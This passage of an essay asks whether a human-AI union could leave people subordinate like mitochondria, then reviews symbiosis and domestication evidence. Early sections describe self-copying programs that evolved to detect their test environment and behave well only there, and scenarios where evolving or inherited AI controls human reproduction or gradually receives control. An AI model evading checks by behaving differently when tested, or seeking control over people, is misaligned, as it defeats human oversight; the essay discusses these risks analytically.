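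On the second route, AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves and then form partnerships with people. Rainey expects conflicts of interest, though he expects both sides to keep some autonomy, as partners in nature often do. Either partner could therefore end up in the mitochondrion's place, probably depending on which one gained control over the other's reproduction.

People might not stay in control. In his essay, Rainey recalls an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with small computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. To prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. Before long, mutants evolved that could recognise the test environment. They paused copying there, passed the test and then went back to copying quickly. Ofria then varied the test environment at random,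 and the programs evolved ways round that too.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that breeders have kept control of animals and plants because the traits they selected did not affect that control. People are likely to select evolving AI for greater intelligence, which could make it harder to control.

On the third route, children inherit AI from their parents, as in Rainey's original proposal. At first the AI would be in the mitochondrion's position, because it could pass to a new generation only when its human partner had a child. But the positions could later reverse. If an inherited assistant chose its user's spouse and decided when the couple should have children, it would control human reproduction, even though its own copying still depended on human births. Rainey says that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees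 that the lineage that started the transition will be in control, and that humans could end up with "an essential but subordinate role".

He adds that the parts have lost autonomy in every known transition. This is true of independent reproduction, partly because losing it is part of what defines a transition, but it need not be true of autonomy in the other senses.

Rainey's most practical example is the business. Firms differ and compete, but they don't normally have offspring. Suppose an AI contained a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and way of making decisions. Someone could copy the AI to another city, where it would recruit new staff and run a firm much like the first. Competition would then favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and Rainey expects those firms to hire, train and keep people who comply with the AI.

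This would avoid Nejad Kourki's objection that societies do not reproduce, and it could happen quickly. A firm that opened one branch a year would go through 25 cycles in one human generation. But the employees would not be like mitochondria, because the firm would recruit them afresh each time and their children would play no part in its reproduction. They would be subordinate at work, as many employees already are, and their freedom would depend on whether they could find another employer that ran differently. The firm would also have less reason to look after them, since it could replace them without waiting for their children to grow up.

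### Would the composite have a mind?

Natural selection can act on a tree as an individual, but few people think a tree has a mind. Humans combined with AI could likewise form an individual that natural selection acts on but that has no mind of its own. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what such a composite would need to be a *cognitive individual*, one that thinks as a single system.

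Shi argues that to become one individual, a human and an AI must share representations and change them together. Both must be able to draw on the same record of events, and a change on one side must alter what the other can remember or work out. An AI that only affects a person's decision doesn't meet this standard. The record must also last beyond a single conversation and serve different purposes, such as planning and understanding other people. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration.

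| Level | What the AI does | How common Shi thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | It helps with a task, and taking it away would leave the person's habits of thought unchanged | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | It organises or retrieves information, but the person sets the goals and judges the results | Common |
| Recurrent functional coupling | It and the person develop lasting routines in which each responds to the other | Emerging |
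| Partial informational integration | It shares records with the person, so that their past interactions shape what both do next | Possible with AI agents and workflows |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | It and the person jointly maintain and revise representations that serve the person's goals | Not established |

Dependence alone does not put anyone at the highest level. A driver may depend completely on a navigation system to find her way, but the system is still outside her mind. Shi would look for stronger evidence, such as a person's recollection changing the AI's record, which in turn changes what the person remembers.

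These tests may be too easy to pass. A married couple nearly passes them by correcting each other's memories of a holiday and using those memories to plan the next one, yet nobody thinks the couple has one mind. Shi says the highest level also requires a shared way of representing events, but this is hard to establish by observing how two partners influence each other.

If he is right about present systems, the most advanced combinations of people and AI do not think as one. Any benefit from combining could then go only to the members, because there would be no larger mind to receive it. Even a composite that met his tests might have no welfare, since a system can store and revise information without feeling anything.

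Shi wants users to be able to reject or delete what an AI records about them, partly because an error in a lasting record can influence later decisions. Rainey's copying rule would make this problem worse. If a mother's assistant wrongly recorded that she could not be trusted with money, her daughter's assistant might start with the same false assumption about the family.

### Merging as a precaution

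Rainey fears that a union with AI would subordinate people. But Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, recommends pursuing such a union because he thinks the alternatives may be worse.

Estep argues that today's leading AI models have no final goal of their own. In his view, they work on whatever their users ask for, and contain goals "as a river contains water". He is replying to a theory about dangerous AI from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They held that an AI with almost any final goal would have reason to protect itself, improve its abilities and acquire resources, because these would help it reach the goal.

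Estep argues that the companies that build the models do these things for them, by protecting them from theft and interference, making them more capable and buying ever more computing power. The companies also let the models do more of the work. He cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. He thinks people could gradually hand control to AI in this way without the AI ever trying to take it. He calls this process *instrumental succession* and proposes continued merger as "a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance".

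Whether merging would be a good hedge depends on the kind of merger. Estep says models trained on human writing represent the current state of human-AI merger, because they have absorbed human values from that writing. Such a model may treat people well for that reason. But its ability to copy itself does not depend on people surviving or reproducing, so it is not a merger in Rainey's sense.

Rainey's third route would give the AI a stake in human survival, because it could pass to a new generation only if people had children. This might well protect humanity from extinction, and it would keep people relevant, since the composite could not reproduce without them. But Rainey's example of what he fears is mitochondria, which are neither extinct nor irrelevant. A merger could therefore achieve both of Estep's aims and still leave people with no control over their lives. If engineers later removed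 the rule that tied the AI's copying to human births, people would also lose the protection that came from being needed.

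## Did the ancestors of mitochondria gain from being absorbed?

Stewart calls mitochondria enslaved, and Rainey fears that people could end up in their position. A defender of integration can reply that the bacteria that became mitochondria did very well by being absorbed, because nearly every cell of every animal, plant and fungus now contains their descendants. Since mitochondria probably can't feel anything, the dispute is about whether absorption helped the bacteria survive and reproduce.

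A *symbiont* lives in or on another organism, its *host*, and an *endosymbiont* lives inside the host's cells or body. Biologists call the relationship a *mutualism* if both partners leave more descendants together than they would apart.

### From about 1,200 genes to 37

The ancestor of mitochondria lived more than a billion years ago, so biologists must infer its traits from its living relatives. These may be the Rickettsiales, bacteria that live as parasites inside other cells. If so, according to Michael Lynch's textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis*, the ancestor had about 1,200 genes and a flagellum, and could produce usable energy and fatty acids. Bacteria that live independently often have more genes. *Caulobacter crescentus*, a freshwater species from the same group, the Alphaproteobacteria, has nearly 4,000.

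Human mitochondrial DNA has 37 genes, only 13 of which encode proteins. The total of 37 is about 3% of the lower estimate for the ancestor and about 1% of the number in *Caulobacter*. Mitochondria have therefore lost far more genes than the body cells in McShea's complexity drain.

Many of the missing genes moved to the cell's nucleus. When a mitochondrion breaks up, some of its DNA can end up in one of the host's chromosomes. The other mitochondria still have their own copies, so at first nothing changes. But if the new copy begins to work and its protein can get into the mitochondria, mutations can destroy the mitochondrial copies without harming the cell. The mitochondria then depend on the nucleus for that protein.

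Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, describe how the import system that brings these proteins in also lets the host insert its own proteins into the mitochondrion's membrane. One protein in that membrane exports ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work, in exchange for its spent form. Zachar and Boza think this protein probably came from the host. If the symbionts had evolved it themselves, any mutant that stopped giving away ATP would have outgrown the others in the same cell.

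The host became dependent too, because it stopped making usable energy at its own outer membrane and relied on the mitochondria instead. Most biologists now think the host was an archaeon, a member of the other major group of simple cells alongside bacteria. If they are right, the host also lost most of its original metabolism, since the genes that run metabolism in complex cells today come mainly from bacteria.

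Lynch points out that this mutual dependence could have arisen without either partner gaining. The host had to lose one important function that the symbiont could perform, and the symbiont had to lose one essential gene to the nucleus. After that, neither could leave, even if both had been better off before.

Being useful to the host did not always protect mitochondria either. *Monocercomonoides exilis*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of chinchillas, has no mitochondria, although its ancestors did. It gets its energy by breaking down sugar without oxygen. Its ancestors also acquired bacterial genes for making iron-sulphur clusters, small components that many proteins need and that mitochondria usually help to make. Once the lineage had another way to make these clusters, it could lose its mitochondria, which could no longer live outside a cell.

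### Power struggles

In the 2017 article *Endosymbiosis*, Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued that biologists had been too quick to assume that endosymbiotic relationships are mutualisms, including those involving mitochondria and the bacteria that supply many insects with nutrients. They see these relationships as power struggles, and argue that whether a partner seems to gain depends partly on what we compare its situation with. Richards and Moran (2024) likewise write in *Symbiosis* that even in long-established partnerships, selection often favors traits in each species that harm the other.

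Keeling had also worked on a case in which the host seems to treat its symbionts as disposable. *Hostage situation or harmony?*, a 2017 article from the University of British Columbia, describes *Euplotes*, a single-celled organism that can't survive without certain bacteria. It takes them up from its surroundings and later discards them for fresh ones. Vittorio Boscaro, who led the study, says the bacteria gain nothing from this. But the researchers worked mainly from the bacteria's genomes, which can show that lineages keep dying out inside their hosts, but not how many descendants those lineages would have left outside.

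Symbionts can also gain power over their hosts. In *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, Sullivan (2017) describes relationships he calls addictive, in which a symbiont becomes part of a basic process in the host and creates a need the host did not have before.

*The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) reviews an experiment in which the biologist Kwang Jeon saw a need of this kind develop. Bacteria infected his amoebae, slowed their growth and killed some of them. Five years later, infected amoebae contained just as many bacteria but grew normally. Jeon then exchanged nuclei between these amoebae and the original strain, and found that the evolved nucleus could no longer survive without the bacteria. The amoebae had only returned to normal growth and had become dependent on the infection,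 though Sørensen and colleagues count the result as a mutualism.

Mutual dependence doesn't show that either partner has gained. To find out, researchers have to separate the partners, which is impossible with mitochondria but possible with some younger partnerships.

### Algae that grow faster alone

*Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism, is green because it contains hundreds of algae, usually called *Chlorella*. The algae use sunlight to make sugar and release more than half of the carbon they capture to the host, which supplies them with nitrogen. Each partner can live alone, and researchers can separate them with ultrasound or chemicals.

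Lowe, Minter and colleagues, in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* (2016), compared how *Paramecium* and its algae grew together and apart at different levels of light. In the dark, the algae gave *Paramecium* little benefit, and it grew faster without them. The algae became more useful as the light increased, and in bright light hosts did far better with them. But the algae grew faster alone at every level of light, and the disadvantage of living in a host increased with brightness, so the relationship was worst for the algae when it was best for the host.

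The host also controlled how many algae it contained, keeping the most in dim light and fewer in darkness or bright light. According to a mathematical model that Sørensen and colleagues describe, this gives the host the most carbon for each unit of nitrogen it uses. *Paramecium* eventually digests or expels algae that stop producing sugar. Measurements of photosynthesis suggested that the algae inside the host were more short of nitrogen than those outside it.

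Reef corals and their algae are a more extreme example. Sørensen and colleagues cite a study in which the algae doubled in number every 3 days when living alone but only every 70 to 100 days inside a coral. At those rates, one free-living alga could leave more than eight million descendants in 70 days (23 doublings), while an alga in a coral would leave two at most.

This comparison greatly exaggerates what the algae give up, because free-living algae don't multiply like that for long. In a free-living population that stays about the same size, each cell leaves on average one surviving descendant per generation, however fast it can divide. The other descendants starve, or die from viruses or predators. An alga may do better dividing slowly in a safe place than quickly in a dangerous one.

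The experiments on *Paramecium* therefore show that its algae grow more slowly inside it, but not that they leave fewer descendants in a real pond. Sørensen and colleagues mention that the host may protect the algae from strong sunlight and viruses, benefits that growth rates measured in a flask would not show. They still think that only the host benefits from the exchange of nutrients. Whether the algae benefit overall may also depend on their surroundings. *Environment-dependent mutualism–parasitism transitions in the incipient symbiosis* (Kamal, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar but younger partnership shifts between mutualism and parasitism as conditions change.

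### Twenty comparisons

To see whether symbionts generally gain, Hoang, Salguero-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness*, combined results from 63 studies. They included symbionts that help their hosts in at least some conditions, as well as some common ones with no known harmful effects. Only 11 of the studies, with 20 comparisons between them, measured how the same symbiont did both with and without its host. For each comparison, Hoang and colleagues calculated

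(fitness in symbiosis − fitness outside) / fitness in symbiosis,

where fitness was, for example, the number of symbionts, their growth rate or their survival.

The average effect of hosts on the symbionts was not significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.531). If hosts had no effect on average, chance alone would produce a result at least this far from zero about half the time. The analysis therefore does not support the common assumption that these symbionts gain.

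The analysis doesn't show that symbionts lose by living in a host either. The results varied widely between species, and with only 20 comparisons the analysis could easily have missed a real gain or loss. The formula also gives losses more weight than gains. If a symbiont leaves 40 descendants in a host and 10 outside, the result is +75%, but if the numbers are reversed, it is −300%. Hoang and colleagues took cube roots to make extreme values less influential, which reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. They found no significant loss even though their method exaggerated losses, but the extreme values also made any effect harder to detect.

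Another difficulty they point out is that a host usually has much less room for symbionts than the environment outside. A bacterium may reach larger numbers in a flask simply because the flask is bigger. The flask may also contain far more food than the bacterium would find in nature.

For mitochondria, the most serious limitation is that the analysis could not include symbionts that can't grow without a host. Hoang and colleagues list 35 well-known species of this kind. They are the symbionts most like mitochondria, and nobody can measure how well they would do alone.

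### Losing the way back

Even if someone could keep such a symbiont alive outside its host, comparing its life there with its life inside would be misleading. In *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* (2024), Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman explain that adapting to a host can make a symbiont worse at living alone. This can happen slowly, as unused genes decay, or quickly, if a mutation that helps the symbiont inside the host also harms it outside.

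In one experiment, researchers replaced a bacterium that stinkbugs need with *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium. The insects did badly at first, but after the researchers had passed the bacteria from insect to insect for two years, some strains helped the insects grow and mature. A single mutation in either of two genes was enough to make the original strain a useful symbiont. These genes regulate hundreds of others, and the evolved bacteria grew less well on their own.

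*Vibrio fischeri*, a glowing bacterium that lives in squid, showed a similar trade-off. When researchers moved it into new species of squid, mutations in one regulatory gene made it better at colonising them and worse at living outside. The trade-off does not always appear, however. In another experiment, where *Vibrio* evolved outside squid, populations kept in alkaline conditions became worse at living in squid, but those kept in acidic conditions or at changing levels of acidity became better at it.

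Suppose a bacterium leaves ten descendants outside a host and four inside. After its lineage adapts to the host, it leaves six inside but only three outside. A biologist who tests the adapted bacterium will find that it does twice as well in the host and may conclude that it gains from living there. But it leaves four fewer descendants than its ancestor did outside. Likewise, the fact that a mitochondrion would die outside a cell is no evidence that its ancestors gained by moving in.

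### When the symbiont exploits the host

So far the evidence has mostly suggested that hosts exploit symbionts, but Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, argue that the reverse is more likely. Their preprint presents a mathematical model and computer simulations rather than observations. It begins with two partners that already can't live apart, and lets both evolve. A trait *s* of the symbiont is positive if the symbiont supplies the host with resources and negative if it takes them. A trait *h* of the host is positive if the host extracts resources from the symbiont. Their fitnesses are

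host: *e*^(α*s* + δ*h*)

symbiont: *e*^(−β*s* − ε*h*),

where the four Greek letters are positive numbers that measure how strongly each trait affects each partner.

Selection acts on *s* in two opposite directions. Within a host, symbionts that take more outgrow those that take less. But hosts whose symbionts supply more leave more offspring. Which effect wins depends partly on numbers, because chance interferes less with selection in large populations. If there are *N* hosts with *K* symbionts each, and *m* is the chance that a host picks up a symbiont from outside in any generation, symbionts evolve to supply the host only when

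α*N* > β(2*Nm* + *K*).

When symbionts pass only from parent to offspring, *m* is 0. If α and β are equal and each host has 1,000 symbionts, the host comes out ahead as long as there are more than 1,000 hosts. But if half the hosts pick up a symbiont from outside in every generation, *m* is ½ and the right side becomes β(*N* + 1,000). This is larger than α*N* however many hosts there are, so the symbionts evolve to exploit the hosts.

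Lynch and colleagues conclude that the symbiont usually exploits the host, and that a host can enslave its symbionts only under a narrow range of conditions. Often both partners evolve to take from each other, and the host ends up no better off than before.

Mitochondria, however, seem to meet those narrow conditions, because they pass almost entirely from parent to offspring and single-celled hosts can be extremely numerous. The model predicts that the symbiont in such a partnership will evolve to serve the host. The model also cannot show whether the ancestors of mitochondria lost by being absorbed, because it begins when the partners are already inseparable. A fitness of 1 in the model means that neither partner has since evolved to help or harm the other, so a bacterium could have lost most of its descendants by becoming trapped and still start with a fitness of 1.

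The preprint does raise a good question about whether the host benefited. Lynch and colleagues say nobody has shown that either partner in such a relationship ended up with more energy than it had before they met. Lynch's textbook reports that complex cells grow no faster than bacteria of similar size, although many biologists believe that mitochondria gave these cells an enormous energy boost. The bacterium may therefore have lost its independence without the host gaining the advantage that people usually assume.

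Mitochondria can still harm their hosts. In most plants, they are inherited through seeds but not through pollen, so a mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen doesn't reduce the number of offspring that inherit them. It increases that number if the plant can use the saved resources to make more seeds. If a plant makes 100 seeds and fathers 100 more on other plants, its mitochondria reach the first 100, while a typical gene in its nucleus reaches half of all 200, which is also 100. If the plant makes no pollen but produces 110 seeds, its mitochondria reach 110 and the nuclear gene only 55.

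Mutations like this have caused male sterility in many plant species, and nuclear genes that restore pollen production have evolved in response. The mitochondria in these plants are thus not wholly de-Darwinized, and in this respect they have not completely lost Keeling and McCutcheon's power struggle. But their success is limited, since they still can't live without the plant.

The number of mitochondria shows that absorption was no disaster for their lineage as a whole, but not that the lineage did better than it would have done outside other cells. If five trillion of a person's cells contain 200 mitochondria each, that person has a quadrillion of them, but most die with the body. Some free-living Alphaproteobacteria are also among the most abundant cells in the ocean, so absorption was not necessary for reaching large numbers.

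### Compared with what?

Whether the ancestors of mitochondria gained depends on what would have happened to them otherwise, which depends on how they got inside. Zachar and Boza discuss several possibilities. The host may have been a predator that swallowed bacteria and failed to digest some of them, or it may have stored living prey to eat when food was short. The bacterium may have been a parasite that entered by itself. Or the two may have lived side by side, each using the other's waste, before one moved into the other. Zachar and Boza say there is no direct evidence for any of these accounts, but they consider predation or parasitism more likely than an exchange of waste.

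The trapped bacterium from the discussion of kinship left two descendants if it helped its host, and its free-living relatives left five. The table compares those two descendants with four alternatives, and all the numbers are invented.

| What the bacterium would otherwise have done | Descendants it would have left | Effect of living in the host |
|---|---|---|
| Lived freely, with no hosts around | 5 | Loss of 3 |
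| Lived freely, but spent resources on avoiding capture | 1.5 | Gain of 0.5 |
| Been swallowed and digested | 0 | Gain of 2 |
| Lived in the host as a parasite that the host could not control | 8 | Loss of 6 |

The second row comes from an idea of the theorists Richard Law and Ulf Dieckmann, which Sørensen and colleagues describe. In their model, a host captures members of another species, and those that remain free must use resources to defend themselves. If defence takes enough resources, the victims do better inside the host than outside, and selection can favour their transmission from parent host to offspring. The relationship is then a mutualism by the usual definition. But the victims would still have done best in a world without the host, and escape becomes much harder once they pass only from parent host to offspring.

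Comparing life inside the host with being digested overstates what the bacterium gained, because the host itself posed the danger. A kidnapper who feeds a hostage has not done the hostage a favour, even though the hostage would otherwise starve. The comparison is fairer if other predators would have eaten the bacterium anyway, because then the host did protect it.

If the bacterium was a parasite, it gained at first and may have lost later. Sørensen and colleagues cite a study that reconstructed the origins of 42 kinds of beneficial bacterial symbiont and concluded that 32 began as parasites and 9 as mutualists, with one case unclear. If the ancestor of mitochondria resembled the Rickettsiales, it had a protein for taking ATP from its host, whereas mitochondria now supply ATP to the rest of the cell.

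The remaining possibility, that the partners began by exchanging waste, is the most favourable to Turchin and Heylighen, because both partners could have gained from the start. However, selfish mutants might take without giving. *Eco-evolutionary modelling of microbial syntrophy indicates the robustness of cross-feeding over cross-facilitation* tests this objection with a mathematical model. Cooperative partnerships eventually outcompete selfish mutants when each partner feeds on waste that would otherwise slow the other's growth, but the mutants eventually undermine the relationship if the partners instead secrete enzymes to help each other feed. A peaceful origin is therefore possible in theory, though no other exchange of waste between simple cells is known to have led one to live inside the other.

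Comparing mitochondria with their free-living relatives today is also biased, because those relatives belong to the lineages that survived. If most free-living bacteria of that time left no living descendants, the mitochondrion's ancestor would probably have left none either had it stayed outside its host. Its relatives today show that a lineage could survive alone, but not how likely this was.

The evidence is therefore too weak to show whether the bacteria gained or lost descendants by being absorbed. It is much clearer that their lineage lost the ability to live and reproduce independently. Stewart's word "enslaved" fairly describes how much control the host has, but the lineage would not necessarily have done better outside. Its survival for more than a billion years does not show that the host benefited it, either.

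### What would settle it

The link between mitochondria and the Rickettsiales is uncertain, and one recent analysis places mitochondria outside all the known Alphaproteobacteria. If biologists found bacteria that branched off just before mitochondria did, the genes of those bacteria might show whether the ancestor of mitochondria lived freely or as a parasite. A living cell with a half-integrated mitochondrion would be even more useful, because it might show which partner controlled the other first, but biologists know of none.

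Experiments could show how such partnerships usually turn out. Researchers would need to count the symbionts' deaths as well as their divisions, inside and outside the host, with the predators and viruses they would meet in nature. They would also need to freeze samples of the original strain, to compare later generations with their ancestors instead of with symbionts that had already lost the ability to live alone. Sørensen and colleagues suggest varying how many free-living symbionts die and how easily symbionts move between hosts. If the symbionts left more descendants inside only when life outside was very dangerous, the case that the ancestors of mitochondria gained would depend on how dangerous the ancient environment was.

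*Paramecium* and its algae are well suited to experiments on how partnerships evolve, since each partner can live alone. *De Novo Genome Sequence Assembly of the Algal Endosymbiont Micractinium conductrix* provides a nearly complete genome for one of these algae, which will make it easier to identify mutations that arise during such experiments. But mitochondria apparently arose only once, so even if most symbionts in these experiments gained, the ancestor of mitochondria could have been an exception.

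## Does the success of domesticated species count as a benefit to them?

Cattle and chickens have clearly multiplied under human control, whereas nobody knows whether the ancestors of mitochondria left more descendants by moving into other cells. But cattle and chickens can suffer, so a domesticated species can grow in numbers while the lives of its members get worse.

### How much they have multiplied

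In the 1850s, the world's wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues. The paper estimates that people and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, where the researchers did the work, and now make up only about 5% of the total. Cattle alone weigh some 420 million tonnes, according to a 2023 estimate in Scientific American's *All of humanity weighs six times as much as all wild mammals*. That is seven times the weight of all wild mammals on land and at sea.

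Wild mammals are hard to count. Santini and colleagues used local population densities to estimate that 158 wild mammal species weigh 55 million tonnes in total. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, rejected the method because it gave unreasonably large populations, with ten species making up about 85% of the weight. But even if Santini and colleagues' estimate were right, cattle would weigh more than seven times as much as those 158 species.

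Birds show a similar pattern. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that domestic poultry together weigh about three times as much as all wild birds. Bennett, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere*, put the number of living chickens at 22.7 billion, about fifteen times the population of the red-billed quelea, the most abundant wild bird. Wild birds of all species still outnumber poultry, by slightly more than 50 billion to 27 billion, according to *Utilizing Flaxseed as an Antimicrobial Alternative in Chickens*. Together, these estimates imply that the average domestic bird is five or six times as heavy as the average wild one.

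Domestic cattle have also outlasted the aurochs, their wild ancestor, which people hunted to extinction by 1627. But *The genomic legacy of aurochs hybridisation in ancient and modern Iberian cattle* notes that the wild forms of dogs, pigs and goats survive. Domestication therefore wasn't the only way for a large mammal to survive alongside people.

### What changed in the animals

In *Intensive human contact correlates with smaller brains* (2021), Balcarcel and colleagues compared the brains of aurochs with those of 317 domestic cattle from 71 breeds. Domestic cattle had smaller brains, and the difference was greatest in the breeds that people handle most and select most strongly for docility. Balcarcel says in Cattle Range's *Domesticated cows have significantly smaller brains than bullfighting cattle* (2021) that dairy cows' brains were on average 30.6% smaller than those of aurochs. The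 reduction was about half as large in bullfighting cattle, which breeders select for aggression.

Other domestic animals have smaller brains too, but researchers may have overestimated some of the losses. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* reports measurements of 92 skulls from wild, captive, feral and domestic pigs and boars. Domestic pigs' brains were 18% smaller than those of wild boars, whereas earlier work had put the difference at 30% to 40%. Wild boars raised in captivity had slightly larger brains than other wild boars, so captivity during an animal's own life probably doesn't explain the reduction.

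Balcarcel and colleagues attribute the smaller brains of cattle to selection for docility, food supplied by people and the absence of predators. This resembles McShea's explanation for why body cells have fewer parts than free-living cells, since an animal that people feed and protect can manage with less too. But brain size is a crude measure of what an animal can do, and a dairy cow with a smaller brain may suffer as much as an aurochs did. If she has lost some of her ancestors' fear of people, she may even be better off in a barn than they would have been.

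These changes may not all come with tameness. In a Russian experiment that began in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and his successors bred farm foxes for friendliness to people, and many of the foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches. Many biologists took this as evidence that selecting for tameness alone produces a whole set of changes. Lord and colleagues challenged this in 2020, partly because the foxes came from fur farms, where people had bred them for decades and some of these traits had already appeared. If this criticism is right, biologists can't infer what one species lost from what happened to another. The evidence on cattle brains comes from comparing cattle with aurochs, so it doesn't depend on the foxes.

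The changes in *broilers*, chickens raised for meat, are much more clearly harmful. Breeding for meat intensified in the United States in the early 1950s, and a modern broiler weighs four to five times as much as one from a 1957 breed. It grows three times as fast as a red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor. Bennett and colleagues explain that its leg and breast muscles grow so quickly that its heart and lungs are small for its body. Many broilers go lame. Bennett and colleagues also cite a study in which keeping the birds alive for nine weeks instead of five raised their mortality sevenfold.

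The domestic silkmoth has lost the ability to fly over more than 5,000 years of domestication, while its wild ancestor flies strongly over long distances, according to *A muscle-centered hierarchical breakdown underlies flight loss during silkworm domestication*. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Flight Muscle and Wing Mechanical Properties are Involved in Flightlessness*, compared three domestic strains with wild silkmoths. The domestic moths had heavier bodies, more weight per unit of wing area, wings that bent more easily, and a smaller share of their weight in flight muscle. We are much less certain that moths can suffer than that chickens can, so the silkmoth is better evidence of lost independence than of lost welfare.

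### Counting birds and counting weeks

Farmers usually slaughter broilers at five to seven weeks old, while red junglefowl live for three to eleven years in captivity. Suppose a shed always holds 1,000 broilers and each lives for six weeks. The shed then takes in about 8,700 new birds a year (52 / 6 × 1,000), while a captive flock of 1,000 junglefowl that each live for three years needs only about 333. Both places hold 1,000 birds on any given day, but 26 broilers live and die, one after another, in the lifetime of one junglefowl.

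If faster growth allows the farmer to slaughter the broilers in the shed at five weeks instead of seven, the number of batches rises from about 7.4 a year to 10.4, and the farm needs 40% more chicks. Chickens have then become more successful by the number of chicks hatched, but only because each of them dies sooner.

These figures make life in the wild look better than it is, because captive junglefowl have food and protection. In a wild population that stays about the same size, if a hen hatches 20 chicks in her life, typically only two survive to breed, and many of the others die very young. The average wild chick might not live much longer than a broiler. Lifespan alone therefore doesn't show that broilers are worse off. Their lameness and failing organs are stronger evidence.

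Most broilers also have no part in their species' reproductive success. Farmers slaughter them before they mature, and the eggs for the next batch come from separate breeding flocks. Three companies supply 90% of the world's broiler chicks. A broiler is more like a body cell than a junglefowl because only others of its kind reproduce, though unlike a cell, it may well care whether it can use its legs.

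### Domestication as a bargain

The best-known case that domestication benefited the animals is the journalist Stephen Budiansky's *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), which he wrote partly in anger at the animal rights movement. According to Publishers Weekly, he argued that since the end of the Ice Age some species had found it advantageous to live near people for food and protection. On his account, people did not plan domestication, and it worked only with species whose behaviour already suited it. In that sense, the choice was mutual.

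First Things' *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*, a mostly admiring review, describes the mechanism Budiansky proposed. Young animals are friendlier and less wary than adults, and people favoured animals that stayed that way. Over many generations this produced "permanent juveniles" that depend on people for care. Budiansky did not consider this a disaster, because species that joined people spread while many wild ones declined. He thought horses would have died out without domestication. Even cattle raised for slaughter get the survival of their kind in return.

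Domestication need not have begun with capture. Dogs and cats may well have started as scavengers around human settlements, and the bolder ones could have left more offspring because they got more to eat. If so, the first animals to approach people probably benefited.

But a species can't make a bargain, and the animals that approached those settlements could not have agreed to anything on behalf of their descendants. Their living conditions have also changed. A junglefowl that ate a farmer's spilled grain could still fly up into a tree at night, whereas a broiler spends its life in a shed with as many as 50,000 others. The early advantages of living near people are not evidence that chickens benefit from it today.

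It is also odd to count the survival of a species as a benefit to its individual members. A cow on her way to slaughter gains nothing from cattle still existing in a hundred years. Humans can care about whether their species survives, but there is little reason to think that cattle do.

Budiansky held that people, as the dominant partner in the bargain, are responsible for the animals in their care, so someone could accept his history of domestication and still condemn broiler farming. But the reviewer for First Things found that this responsibility amounted to little more than accepting that large evolutionary forces are inevitable, a duty that gives chickens very little protection.

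### Domestication as mutualism

In *Core questions in domestication research* (2015), the archaeologist Melinda Zeder defines domestication more carefully, as a mutualism in which both partners evolve in response to each other. The domesticator takes a large part in the other species' reproduction and care to secure a steadier supply of something it wants. The domesticated partner gains an advantage over members of its species that remain outside the relationship. Her definition also covers insects that farm other species, and it doesn't require that anyone intended the result.

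On this definition, domesticated animals benefit in the evolutionary sense. *Sheep and wheat domestication in southwest Asia* likewise describes domestication as raising a species' fitness while making it more reliant on humans to survive and reproduce.

Whether domestication seems to benefit animals depends heavily on the comparison with those left in the wild. Suppose each wild cow in a region leaves one surviving daughter on average. People start keeping some of the cattle, take over the best pasture and hunt the rest. A cow in the herd now leaves 1.2 surviving daughters and a wild cow only 0.8. The herd cow leaves 50% more than the wild one, but only 20% more than cows did before herding. Half of the gap exists because people made life in the wild worse. People did the same kind of harm in reality when they hunted the aurochs to extinction. Comparing cattle with the aurochs therefore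 makes domestication look better for cattle than it was, just as comparing a captured bacterium with one that its captor ate makes capture look better than it was.

A mutualism can also be very unequal. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, describes domestication as a specialised mutualism "in which one species controls the fitness of another" to get resources or services. If he is right, a domesticated animal can be both a partner in a mutualism and subordinate. Clement replied that domestication doesn't require control.

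Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, think the definition of domestication need not mention a benefit to the animal or plant. In their view, a domesticated species will not evolve traits that give it no advantage, so requiring a benefit adds nothing. But an advantage in this sense need not be good for the animal or plant. Rapid growth spread among broilers because breeders chose fast-growing parents, and it would count as an advantage however much it hurt the birds.

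### What the critics object to

The historian Yuval Noah Harari accepts nearly all of the evidence about numbers. In a passage from his book *Sapiens* that appears in Stone Pier Press' *How animals lost out to humans*, he calls the agricultural revolution "a wonderful boon" for chickens, cattle, pigs and sheep if success is measured by the number of DNA copies. He objects that this measure ignores the suffering and happiness of individuals. In *Industrial farming is one of the worst crimes in history*, a 2015 essay, he writes that the collective success of domesticated species came with "unprecedented individual suffering".

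Nobody has measured the suffering of wild animals well enough to establish that farm animals suffer more than any animals before them. Wild animals starve, freeze and are killed by predators, as Budiansky emphasised. But Harari's main objection doesn't depend on this comparison. A hen may want food, rest, company and somewhere to scratch about, but she doesn't want there to be 22.7 billion chickens, and the size of the population doesn't measure how often hens get what they want.

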